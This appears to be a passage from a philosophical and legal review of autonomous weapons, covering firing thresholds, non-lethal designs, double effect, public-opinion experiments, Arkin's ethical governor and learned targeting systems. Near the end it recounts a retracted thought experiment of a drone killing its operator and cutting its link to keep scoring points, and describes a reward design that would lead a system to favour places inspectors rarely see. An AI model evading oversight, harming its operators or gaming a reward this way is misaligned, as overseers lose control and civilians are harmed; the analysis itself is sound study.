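| A machine alone | 0.02*F* | 0.98 |
| A machine guarding one person | 1.02*F* | 0.50 |
| A machine guarding four people | 4.02*F* | 0.20 |

(The last two rows assume that the attacker will kill everyone the machine is guarding if it does not fire.)

Suppose the figure is the child with the toy gun, and nine out of ten figures who look like this at dusk are attackers. For the first soldier in the table, the expected harm is 0.1*F* if he fires and 0.9*F* if he holds fire. If harm were all that mattered, he should shoot, and he would kill the child. For the machine alone, the expected harm of firing is still 0.1*F*, but that of holding fire is only 0.018*F*, so it should wait.

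A machine can also use the time to find out more, since the toy may be obvious from five metres away. Wood points out in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that a robot can "quite simply get closer" when there is doubt, which we could not reasonably ask of a soldier because it would make him an easy target.

But if four soldiers are asleep in a hut behind the machine, then by this calculation it should shoot the child, even if only one in four such figures is an attacker and the person in its sights is probably harmless.

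### What a rights theorist would reject

A rights theorist will object to weighing the child's death against four other deaths, because she has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed. Many people think it is much worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to prevent someone else from killing one. We could try to allow for this by making *F* ten times as large while leaving the value of the lives in *M* unchanged. The threshold then rises to 0.91 for the lone soldier, 0.998 for the machine alone, and 0.71 for the machine guarding four people.

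Some rights theorists would reject any such number, because they don't think we can justify killing one person by adding up benefits to others. Arkin claims that AWS are acceptable if they distinguish targets better than people do. Sparrow also objects to this claim, because he thinks it depends on the controversial consequentialist view that acts should be judged by their results. Under Simpson and Müller's fairness test, the army would have to justify the setting to the child herself, and the presence of four men in the hut may not be enough of a reason.

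The calculation also assigns no harm to a real attacker's death. This is hard to accept when the person killed is the deceived conscript, and harder still when it is a defender shot by an invader's machine. If *K* is the harm of killing a real attacker, the expected harm of firing becomes (1 − *p*)*F* + *pK*, and the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *M* − *K*).

If *K* is greater than *M*, the threshold is above 1, and no amount of certainty is enough. A machine with nobody to protect has an *M* of 0.02*F*, so it should not kill the conscript to save itself if his death is even a twentieth as bad as the death of a harmless person. For a lone invader facing a defender whose death is as bad as anyone's, *K* and *M* both equal *F*, and the threshold is exactly 1. The invader would need to be more than certain, which fits McMahan's view that he should not be shooting at all.

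The figures are invented, and nobody could measure *F* or *K*. But the threshold for an unaccompanied machine will be far above the soldier's under any theory that gives weight to the lives on both sides.

### Machines that disable instead of killing

Wood goes further and argues that autonomous weapons should not be lethal. He accepts, for the sake of argument, their supporters' claims that the weapons aim better than people, process information faster, feel no fear or anger, and can take risks to make sure of a target. His argument is that machines this good don't need to kill.

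In a war between states, each army tries to inflict casualties, meaning people who can no longer fight, whether dead or alive. A machine that can move closer and hit a knee can put a soldier out of action without aiming to kill him. If that works as well as killing him, killing him is needless. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, states that disabling soldiers is enough for victory.

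Wood thinks the case is stronger when the machine is fighting insurgents. They are harder to tell from civilians, so more of the machine's targets will be people it should not attack. A state that treats insurgents as criminals also has to try to arrest them, as police would when raiding a mafia hideout. He likes the engineer John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that takes an enemy's rifle and saws it in half. If killing is the only option, the machine can ask a human for permission.

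The legal part of this argument depends on treating the machine as a weapon, not a soldier. Wood accepts that these treaties do not require soldiers to aim at an enemy's legs. A sniper and an AWS could therefore fire the same bullet at the same man's chest, and only the AWS might break the rule on weapons. One can reply that a bullet does not become more cruel because a computer aimed it. Wood would have to answer that the targeting software is part of the weapon, so a weapon programmed to aim at vital organs is lethal by design.

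His moral argument doesn't need this step. If a machine can capture the conscript at no risk to anyone, it's hard to see what would justify killing him. But it may not be able to, because a bullet in the thigh may cut an artery, and a man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle. Wood accepts that some targets will die, and says what matters is whether the machine is designed to kill them. He also concedes that if lethal machines turn out to be more effective, the argument from necessity no longer rules them out. But Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, so he thinks they must first show that the lethal version has a real advantage.

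Wood's provision for human permission is weaker than it looks. Because some combat is too fast for a human to approve each shot, he allows an operator to give blanket permission for whatever force the machine determines to be appropriate. A commander could give that permission every morning, which would in practice make the machine a lethal autonomous weapon again.

Another drawback of non-lethal force is that a machine would use it on more harmless people. If netting a harmless person is a tenth as bad as shooting her, the threshold for the machine alone falls from 0.98 to 0.83, and for the machine guarding four people to about 0.02. The guarding machine would net nearly everyone who came near the hut. That may be acceptable with nets, but not with bullets aimed at knees, which can cripple a child for life. A rule for non-lethal machines would need a separate limit on how often they may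 use force on people who are probably harmless.

### Lost machines and enemies who take advantage

Valuing a machine at a fiftieth of a life counts only the loss of the machine itself. In a footnote, Wood notes that the money for a replacement could have helped people elsewhere, though he still thinks a machine is worth less than a human life. The harm that follows from losing the machine is larger. If its loss creates a one-in-ten chance that the invaders will surprise and kill five defenders further back, *M* rises by half a life and the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.66.

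This is a serious objection to any rule that machines must always be sacrificed to save civilians. Walzer's due care has two limits, the soldier's life and the success of the mission, and using a machine removes only the first limit. If defenders keep losing machines to save civilians, they will eventually have to send soldiers, which Strawser's principle is meant to avoid.

But commanders could easily exaggerate a machine's importance. Luban rejects as speculation a similar argument that a soldier's life is worth more than a civilian's because the soldier may go on to save others. He points out that the civilian might also have saved people, for instance as a surgeon. The same caution should apply to machines. The deaths of five defenders down the road may count if they are a likely and direct result of losing the machine, but a general feeling that every machine is vital to the war should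 not.

Enemies will also learn how the machine behaves. If it fires only at 98 per cent confidence, attackers can hide their rifles under blankets or send a child ahead of them. Kasher and Yadlin made a similar objection in The New York Review of Books, saying that Margalit and Walzer's rule encourages terrorism. Margalit and Walzer replied that fighters can use civilians as cover only because soldiers are supposed to spare civilians, and that an army can allow for the extra risk in its tactics without giving up the fight.

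The problem is probably worse with machines. Sentries differ in how nervous they are, but every machine with the same software has the same threshold for firing, and an enemy can find it by sacrificing a few decoys. Instead of lowering the threshold, the defenders can put a barrier in front of the machine, post a second machine behind it, or move people out of the hut so that less depends on the first shot. These responses are better because shooting sooner would also kill children who have nothing to do with the deception.

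### The same principle with less at stake

At the bridge, the soldier may fire at a figure that the machine, in the same light, is not allowed to fire at. If having different rules means only this, the machine's lack of a life to defend supports it.

The calculation is the same in every row of the table, and only *M* changes, so the machine does not need a new principle. The threshold also rises for a soldier who is less likely to die, and it would rise almost as far as the machine's if he were behind armour the attacker could not penetrate. The operator of a remotely controlled gun a thousand miles away has no more reason to fire early than an AWS does. Riesen accepts on the Blog of the APA that the argument for non-lethal force applies equally to drones. A machine with people behind it may have to fire as readily as a soldier would.

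A machine can't share the part of the soldier's permission that rests on preferring his own life, however many people it guards. Luban observes that each of us may prefer our own life to a stranger's, even though neither life is worth more. If a soldier could count his own life twice, his threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Luban's one-to-one ceiling rules this out, but someone who accepts a stronger right of self-preference might allow it. Whoever sets the machine's threshold is not choosing between her own life and the child's, so she has no such preference to build in. The same is true of an officer at headquarters who writes the rules of engagement for human soldiers.

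## Whether a machine may do what a soldier may not

The different rules proposed for machines so far have been stricter ones. Eggert worries that the rules could also turn out to be looser. Some acts seem wrong partly because of what the person doing them intends, and a machine might not intend anything. If so, an act that is forbidden to a soldier might be permissible for a machine. She calls this the Problem of Perverting Permissibility and raises it as a difficulty for any theory about machines that harm people.

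### The footbridge and the factory

Eggert uses two familiar cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people think you may turn the trolley but may not push the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

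A common explanation is that you would be using the man on the footbridge, because your plan wouldn't work without him. In the side-track case, your plan would work just as well if the person on the track had stayed at home.

The doctrine of double effect applies this distinction to war. In its usual form, it permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions: the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. Eggert contrasts a tactical bomber, who destroys a weapons factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die, with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. Even if each kills forty people and shortens the war by a month, the doctrine can permit the first raid but not the second. The legal principles of distinction and proportionality draw a similar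 line.

Philosophers disagree about why using someone is wrong. On a victim-centred explanation, pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong because he has a claim not to be used, while on an agent-centred explanation it is wrong because the person pushing him aims at harming him. Eggert thinks the wrong is at least partly agent-centred. A robot's push would lack that part of the wrong, so perhaps the robot may push him. If it may, it's hard to see why an engineer may not put it there. But the engineer may not push the man herself, and it would be strange if she could get around this by building a robot to do it.

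The distinction between doing harm and allowing it might disappear too. Eggert notes that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of robotics doesn't make this distinction, because it forbids a robot both to injure people and to let them come to harm through inaction. If killing an innocent person no longer counted ten times as heavily as failing to save one, the firing threshold for the machine guarding four people in a hut would fall from 71 per cent back to 20 per cent.

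### Why a lack of intentions may not help

Even if a machine does nothing wrong when it acts, it doesn't follow that the act is permitted. A landslide that buries a village does nothing wrong, because landslides have no duties, but that doesn't entitle anyone to start one. If a machine has no intentions, we have to ask what the people who built it and sent it out may do, since they do have intentions.

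Suppose a railway company fits the footbridge with a trapdoor. Whenever a sensor detects a trolley heading for five people, the trapdoor drops whoever is standing on it onto the track. The trapdoor intends nothing, but the company has planned to stop trolleys with people's bodies, and not knowing whose bodies does little to make the plan more acceptable. In the same way, a government that programs drones to bomb blocks of flats until the enemy surrenders has the terror bomber's aim, even if no pilot has it.

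The man who falls through the trapdoor also has much the same complaint as the man someone pushes. If pushing a man is wrong because he has a claim not to be used, he still has that claim when a machine drops him, since his body is still what saves the five. The trapdoor differs from a falling rock, which doesn't use the people it hits, because the company installed the trapdoor to save people this way. So even if only a person can use someone, the man can still object that the company used him.

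Some philosophers deny that intentions affect permissibility. A pilot might bomb the munitions factory as ordered and be secretly delighted that people living nearby will die. His attitude is appalling, but it would be odd if the raid were wrong when he flew it and permissible when a colleague dropped the same bombs. On this view, terror bombing is wrong because there is no adequate reason to kill those civilians, whether a pilot or a machine drops the bombs.

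Eggert's problem is harder to dismiss if nobody intended to kill civilians. Suppose officers tell a machine to end a siege with as few deaths as possible, and it strikes a crowded market because it calculates that this will make the town surrender. No officer wanted or foresaw this. On a purely agent-centred theory, the strike lacks what makes terror bombing wrong, although the officers may have been negligent. That seems to be a reason to doubt the theory more than to accept the strike, because the people in the market were killed to frighten their neighbours, whether a person or a machine worked out the plan. The case can also arise only once, because if the officers know how the machine wins sieges and send it to another town, they are relying on such deaths themselves.

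A better argument for looser rules rests on what people could agree to in advance, not on intentions. Suppose six people know that tomorrow five of them will be on the trolley track and one on the footbridge above it, but not who will be where. Without a robot that would push the one off the bridge to save the five, each has a five in six chance of dying. With the robot, each has a one in six chance, so all six could reasonably vote for it. A bystander has to decide with the man already in front of her, but engineers write a machine's instructions in advance, when such a vote might be possible.

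But in war, the enemy's civilians have no say. An invader may tell them that bombing their homes will lower their overall risk by ending the war sooner, but withdrawing would lower it further. A defender could make the argument more honestly, but it would apply equally to the standing orders of human pilots, which officers also write in advance. The argument therefore doesn't justify letting machines do anything that soldiers may not.

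### Finding out what a machine was aiming at

Eggert describes an autonomous weapon that kills several civilians and destroys a nearby weapons factory. It may have attacked the factory and treated the deaths as a proportionate side effect. Or someone may have hacked it to kill civilians, and the factory was in the way. She argues that we can't morally assess the deaths without knowing why the weapon did what it did, and she doubts that its decisions will always be transparent enough for us to find out.

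This may be less of a problem than it looks, because testers can replay a mission in a simulator, which they can't do with a pilot. They could remove the civilians and see whether the machine does worse by its own measure of success. A terror-bombing machine would do worse because there would be nobody to kill, while a machine whose only goal is to destroy the factory would do just as well. The test would also catch a machine that bombs the factory during the day shift because killing skilled workers delays repairs.

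The replay shows what the machine's plan depends on, which may be all a rule needs, even though it doesn't show whether the machine has intentions. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn (2022) proposes that an action in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. He thinks a weapon meets this standard if it behaves as a responsible soldier would in its place. The terror-bombing machine fails because it targets non-combatants, whether or not it has intentions. Kahn leaves open whether any autonomous weapon can meet the standard.

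### What "never kill civilians" would forbid

Eggert suggests avoiding the problem by basing the machine's rules on its potential victims. Her example, "never kill civilians", rules out terror bombing without anyone having to know what the machine intended.

It also rules out much that IHL allows. The table compares it with a narrower victim-centred rule, "never use civilians", under which a machine may not seek an advantage it would lack if the civilians had been elsewhere. The narrower rule is assumed to apply alongside the ordinary proportionality requirement.

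| What the machine does | IHL | "Never kill civilians" | "Never use civilians" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs a munitions factory, killing three neighbours | Lawful if proportionate | Forbidden | Allowed if proportionate |
| Bombs housing to force a surrender | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Shoots a civilian who is firing a rocket launcher | Lawful | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Shoots the deceived conscript | Lawful | Allowed | Allowed |

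The factory raid shows the largest difference, since Eggert's rule allows no civilian deaths. Read literally, the rule would also stop a machine from firing whenever there was any chance of hitting a civilian, so in practice it would need a limit on acceptable risk. A strict limit would confine AWS to places like the open sea. One clear benefit is that nobody would have to program a machine to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a factory.

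The rule's wording doesn't fit the man with the rocket launcher. He is a civilian, but he has lost his legal protection by taking part in the fighting, and probably his moral protection as well. The conscript is a soldier, so the rule doesn't protect him, although he may have done little or nothing to lose his right to life. A rule based on the victim's rights would protect people who are not liable to be killed, but then the machine would again have to identify them.

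Concern for victims is not enough reason by itself to prefer "never kill" to "let as few people die as possible". Suppose a man is about to throw a grenade into a bus with thirty civilians on board, and another civilian is standing behind him. Eggert's rule forbids a shot that would kill them both. The thirty on the bus have rights too, and they might ask why the rule counts only the death that the machine would cause. The rule can be justified only if killing is worse than letting die, a distinction that Eggert suspects may not apply to machines. An engineer can still program the software to count only the deaths that its own fire would cause, but the reason for doing so comes from what people owe each other.

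The narrower rule handles the cases of the factory and the man with the rocket launcher better, and it still forbids the terror bombing that caused the worry. It also matches the law for soldiers in every row. If this is the right remedy, Perverting Permissibility gives no reason to have different rules for machines.

### Whether people expect machines to sacrifice one for many

In 2015, psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues tested whether ordinary people apply different norms to machines. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several others. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that in the trolley version, participants expected the robot, more than the human, to pull the lever, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

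Three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) found the same asymmetry. People blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* also cites a set of more than 80 randomized experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

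This is weak evidence of public support for looser rules, because pulling a lever kills the one person as a side effect, which many people would permit a human to do anyway. The footbridge case is the one that matters for Eggert's problem. Scheutz and Malle tested a scenario closer to it in 2014, in which the victim's death is a means to saving the others. Participants thought the sacrifice was more wrong and more blameworthy than doing nothing, whether a robot or a human made it.

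Later work also casts doubt on the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, plus a web survey of about 19,000, on a rescue where doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. They evidently thought a machine should take into account who was responsible, as Eggert's rule for AWS would require.

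### A pilot, a drone and an AI

*AI in the Sky* (2019) reports the experiment closest to war. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz adapted the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a missile strike would prevent a terrorist suicide bombing but might kill a child. Commanders have approved the strike. In the first study, 720 online participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. They then said whether this was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

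| Decision | Called the pilot's decision wrong | Called the machine's decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 15% | 28% |
| Cancel | 26% | 20% |

(The figures for the machine combine the drone and the AI.)

Participants therefore judged a machine that launched more harshly than a pilot who did, the reverse of what Perverting Permissibility would predict. They also blamed the machine more, but the difference was small. A second study, with 549 participants, found the same pattern for the AI.

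The researchers then checked whether people held the agents to different norms. Before learning what the agent had done, participants in the second and third studies said what it should do. About 83 per cent said the pilot should launch, 83 per cent said the AI should, and 80 per cent said the drone should. Malle and colleagues concluded that people apply the same norm to all three but accept different justifications. They suggest that people credit a pilot who launches with carrying out an approved order, but see a machine as less a part of the chain of command.

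The third study, with 556 participants, partly supports this. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference in blame between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. An ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame (out of 100) for cancelling than for launching, but a pilot with full authority to decide got only 8.5 points more. The difference between these two gaps fell just short of significance, so the explanation is still tentative. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, likewise conclude from a review of this research that people apply the same norms to artificial and human agents when asked how those agents should decide.

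If they are right, ordinary people separate a rule from the blame for breaking it, and the objection to Eggert's argument from excuses depends on the same distinction. But these participants are a selected group. In the first study, the researchers excluded anyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, which was 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. Riesen, who thinks a weapon can malfunction but can't commit a crime, would presumably have been excluded too.

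### Attitudes to autonomous weapons

Surveys about autonomous weapons mostly ask about approval and blame, not about which rule a machine should follow. In *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how greater autonomy affects whether people approve of strikes that kill civilians, how ethical they think the strikes are, and whom they blame. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three experiments on a representative US sample, asking about support, trust and the blame that drone operators deserve when a mistake kills civilians.

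*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a follow-up by the first team, examined what people object to in these weapons. The team gave each of 999 US citizens one of five versions of a scenario, which raised different concerns. The risk of errors affected attitudes most, and there was only limited evidence that people minded the indignity of being killed by a machine. These results suggest that much of the opposition would shrink if the weapons made fewer errors.

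Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), studied the question in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. Not every experiment finds an aversion to these weapons. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected participants to be less willing to use them but observed the opposite trend.

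These experiments can't show that a norm is correct. More than four in five participants in *AI in the Sky* wanted the strike to go ahead, but the child's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on how many people favor the strike. The experiments can still test whether people share the reaction to the footbridge case that philosophers assume in their readers. If nearly everyone thought a robot may push the man, defenders of a theory that forbids it would have to explain why. The 2014 result gives little evidence that nearly everyone thinks so.

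Public opinion is more directly relevant to norms that depend on convention, as Sparrow thinks respect for enemies partly does, and to legal appeals to public conscience, such as the Martens Clause. Even then, the stability of that opinion matters. The Axios article *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already building them. A rival's weapons programme may be a reason to want such weapons, but it doesn't affect whether killing someone with one is disrespectful.

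## How rules are built into a weapon

A treaty can require "constant care" and leave officers to decide what that means in each situation, but engineers have to be more definite. They can write a rule as conditions that software checks before the weapon fires, or train the software on examples or rewards until it behaves as the rule requires.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The classic design with written-out rules is Arkin's "ethical governor". He described it in a 2007 technical report and in his 2009 book, and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor is separate software between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the parts that carry it out. When the robot is about to fire, the governor lets the command through, changes the weapon or the aim point, or blocks the shot.

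The governor needs four kinds of input: the proposed action, sensor data, intelligence from the military's network, and a stored set of rules, which Arkin calls constraints. The sensor data include a class for each possible target, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a number for how certain the classification is.

Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. Other prohibitions come from the rules of engagement, the orders about when troops may use force on a particular mission. These rules can also contain obligations, such as a requirement to engage enemy convoys. The software stores each constraint, whether a prohibition or an obligation, as a logical formula. One prohibition, for example, applies when the sensors have identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

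People must first authorise lethal force for the mission and accept responsibility for it. After that, the governor lets the robot fire only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The certainty of the classification, λ, is at least τ, a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. No prohibition in the forbidden set applies.
3. At least one obligation in the obligatory set applies.
4. Some combination of weapon and aim point keeps the expected civilian harm, *H*, within *L*(*n*), the limit for a target of military importance *n*.

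The third condition makes the governor stricter than IHL by requiring what Communications of the ACM describes as a "human-generated obligation" to engage the target, in addition to legal permission to attack. This partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about machines that use all the force the law allows. But once an officer has entered an obligation to engage enemy soldiers, the robot will fire at every soldier who meets the other conditions, including the cook fetching water.

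To meet the fourth condition, the software starts with the most effective weapon and tests each release point from which that weapon could destroy the target. It discards points that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is above the limit, it tests a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the governor and ran it on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

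The prototype permitted those possible deaths because they fell within a table of limits. Its designers gave each target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. They allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. They chose these values purely for illustration. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concludes that no known governor could assess whether an attack is proportionate. That seems right, because although the prototype estimates the harm, a person has already set the target's value and decided how much harm it justifies.

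Arkin did not present the design as ready for use. The 2007 report describes its own steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). In 2013, Arkin wrote on the website of the radio programme The World that he had in mind narrow missions in a future total war, away from large numbers of civilians.

### The governor at the bridge

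Suppose the invaded country installs a governor in its machine at the bridge. The rules of engagement require the machine to attack enemy soldiers who try to cross. The prohibitions bar attacks on civilians who are not taking part in the fighting and on anyone who is surrendering or wounded. The certainty threshold is 0.90, and the army has rated the enemy soldiers as level 2 targets.

| Who approaches | What the software receives | Result |
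|---|---|---|
| Willing invader | Enemy soldier, certainty 0.96, not surrendering | Fires |
| Deceived conscript | Enemy soldier, certainty 0.96, not surrendering | Fires |
| Defender | Friendly soldier | Holds fire, since no obligation applies |
| Civilian driving ammunition | Enemy supply truck with a civilian driver | Depends on how lawyers classified the driver |
| Child with a toy gun | Enemy soldier, certainty 0.92 | Fires |

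In the last row, the machine applies the rules correctly but still kills the child. Its sensors have misidentified the child as a soldier, so the prohibition on attacking civilians does not stop it. Arkin acknowledges that accurate target identification is a major assumption of his research, and he believes engineers will eventually be able to satisfy it.

The earlier risk calculation would be used to set the threshold. A machine guarding nobody needed a probability of about 0.98 to justify firing, so with that setting it would have spared the child. When certainty is too low, Arkin's system could also move the robot to get a better view, as Wood recommends. But λ is reliable only if the software's probabilities match how often it is right. If only seven in ten of the figures it labels "soldier, 0.92" are really soldiers, a threshold of 0.90 gives much less protection than it appears to.

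Lawyers have to settle the truck driver's disputed status in advance. Even if they enter him as a protected civilian, an officer who regards one death as "low" damage has allowed the strike on the truck, although the machine does not assess whether the ammunition was worth the driver's life.

Arkin's larger design includes other safeguards. In his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) says that designers can build ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour, and that a component modelled on moral emotions can adjust that behaviour after an unethical act. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" that tells operators before a mission what they are responsible for.

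Operators can override constraints, so they can remove good rules as well as correct bad ones. In the survey that Arkin reports, 59 per cent of participants thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so this is not a measure of world opinion. A right to refuse is of no use if the robot's operator can switch off the relevant prohibition.

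### Blocking only the clearest cases

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a narrower design, which they call minimally just autonomy. It only blocks attacks on targets that are clearly off limits, such as a vehicle marked with a red cross, a hospital, or a person who is surrendering. It doesn't determine which attacks would be right.

A block that stops a weapon from attacking ambulances and hospitals needs facts that are relatively easy to establish. Armies paint the red cross on ambulances so that strangers can recognise it from a distance, and a hospital's coordinates can go on a list. The block can only prevent attacks that the weapon would otherwise have made, so it could be useful even on an ordinary guided missile. The benefit would shrink if commanders relied on the block and fired more freely, or if enemy fighters painted red crosses on their trucks.

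At the bridge, the block would protect a soldier with his hands up if the sensors recognised the gesture. It would not protect the child, who carries no protected symbol and isn't surrendering. An autonomous weapon with no other rules could therefore fire at almost anybody. The design makes most sense as an extra check after a person has chosen the target. Arkin's governor, by contrast, also requires a positive reason to fire.

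### Three obstacles to following the law

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, thinks we underestimate how hard it is to follow laws because people do it so easily. His paper *LAWS and the Law* (2024) describes three obstacles for a machine.

Rules differ in how specific they are and in whether they forbid, require or permit an action. "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and put it in" specifies exactly when to act and what to do. "Treat people with respect" applies almost everywhere but doesn't specify the action. The law of war contains rules at many levels of generality, and a single type of formula may not suit them all.

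Another obstacle is that the rules use vague words. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, which could require a great deal or very little depending on how "reasonable" is interpreted. Schieman compares the problem to telling his son not to hit people. He meant the rule to have exceptions, such as "unless they are physically harming you", but found it hard to state them all, and adding "unless strictly necessary" only introduced another vague phrase.

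The third obstacle, which he calls global reasoning, is that a rule often makes sense only alongside other rules and past cases. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer wouldn't guess from the text. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display a recognized emblem. In some counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying medical help, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The people inside may need protection for the same reason as those in an ambulance, but a machine that checks only for emblems would not detect that need.

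A defender of the governor can reply that lawyers can interpret the Hague Regulations beforehand and give engineers the result, so the machine doesn't have to. This removes much of the difficulty for simple missions, but the lawyers have to decide before anyone has seen the situation. Nallur points out that the designer of a rule-based system has to choose the rules in advance, and the system may then handle cases the designer did not foresee badly.

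The soldier who carries a wounded child towards the bridge is such a case. He is neither surrendering nor wounded, so the governor would classify him as a target and the child as collateral damage, and "low" collateral damage is acceptable at level 2. Most human sentries would hold their fire without a specific rule, but an engineer could add a rule against firing on soldiers who carry children only after somebody had thought of the case.

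### Learning from what soldiers did

Instead of writing out every exception, engineers can train a system on human decisions. It might learn from thousands of recorded encounters to fire in circumstances where soldiers fired. But it could also learn the soldiers' mistakes and the allowances that Eggert thinks machines should not have.

Suppose an army has records of 1,000 checkpoint shootings. In 950 the person shot was an attacker, and in 50 the person was harmless. Investigators judged 45 of the 50 mistakes reasonable and blamed nobody for them. If engineers train an autonomous weapon on all 1,000 shootings as examples of what to do, 50 of those examples will be mistakes. Removing only the cases that investigators condemned would still leave 45 mistakes in the training data.

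The engineers would do better to train the system on who each person turned out to be, so that it estimates the probability that someone is an attacker. People would then decide how high that probability must be before the weapon fires. Even this requires accurate records, because if the army lists everyone it kills as an enemy fighter, the system will learn that all 1,000 were attackers. The records also leave out people whom soldiers never shot, so they don't show how harmless people usually behave.

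The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a discussion of a popular book on machine learning, raises the further problem that a neural network's many layers obscure how it reached its output. Investigators may therefore struggle to find out why a weapon fired at the wrong person, or who is to blame. With the governor, they could at least look up which formula was true.

Schieman distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. While typing his article, he was complying with an imaginary rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, but the rule had no influence on him, so nobody could have relied on it to keep his shoes on. He has some sympathy with the reply that this doesn't matter if a machine behaves lawfully, and accepts that a machine that complied without representing the law at all might still leave everyone better off.

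The practical version of this worry is more serious than the philosophical one. A system trained only on lawful attacks might learn never to target civilians, or it might learn to avoid targeting them only in circumstances like those in its training data. It would behave the same way under either rule until something unusual happened, such as a siege that it could end quickly by striking a crowded market. Schieman argues that learned systems do well on cases similar to their training data and badly on cases outside it. How far that holds depends on the system, and he acknowledges that progress in AI has been hard to predict.

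### Rewards that stand in for the rule

In reinforcement learning, engineers give a system points for good results, and it learns by trial and error how to earn them. Engineers have to base the points on something a computer can record, such as a report that a strike hit a person labelled as an enemy, because they cannot directly give points for attacking a lawful target.

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. It lost points when its human operator told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. According to the programme notes of the podcast Law and the Future of War, the drone in reports of the story eventually cut its communications link as well. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that this was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.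 The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates the mistake of rewarding only destroyed missile sites when the designers also want the operator's approval to matter.

A less dramatic error is probably more likely. Suppose engineers give a system 1 point for each attacker it kills and subtract 20 for each civilian death that inspectors record. If *p* is the probability that a person is an attacker and *d* is the probability that inspectors would record a civilian's death, the expected score for firing is *p* − 20*d*(1 − *p*). A system that maximises this expected score will fire when *p* is greater than 20*d*/(1 + 20*d*).

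If inspectors record every civilian death, the weapon fires when the probability that a person is an attacker exceeds about 0.95. If they record only three in ten, that threshold falls to about 0.86. The weapon would then fire at someone who is 90 per cent likely to be an attacker, although the engineers chose the same penalty in both cases. Without any hostility towards civilians or any concept of an inspector, the system might also learn to prefer places where inspectors rarely go, because civilian deaths there are penalised less often.

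Raising the penalty helps only if people record the deaths. Facts that nobody can observe pose the same problem. Nallur notes that a system can learn an ethical policy only from what it can observe, so a designer could not train a weapon to respond to what the conscript believed unless some signal revealed it.

### Language models and the law of war

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns its behaviour in training, but engineers can also put written rules, such as the text of the Geneva Conventions, in its instructions. The model may quote the right article and still choose an unlawful target, so researchers have to test which targets it chooses as well as how it answers questions about the law.

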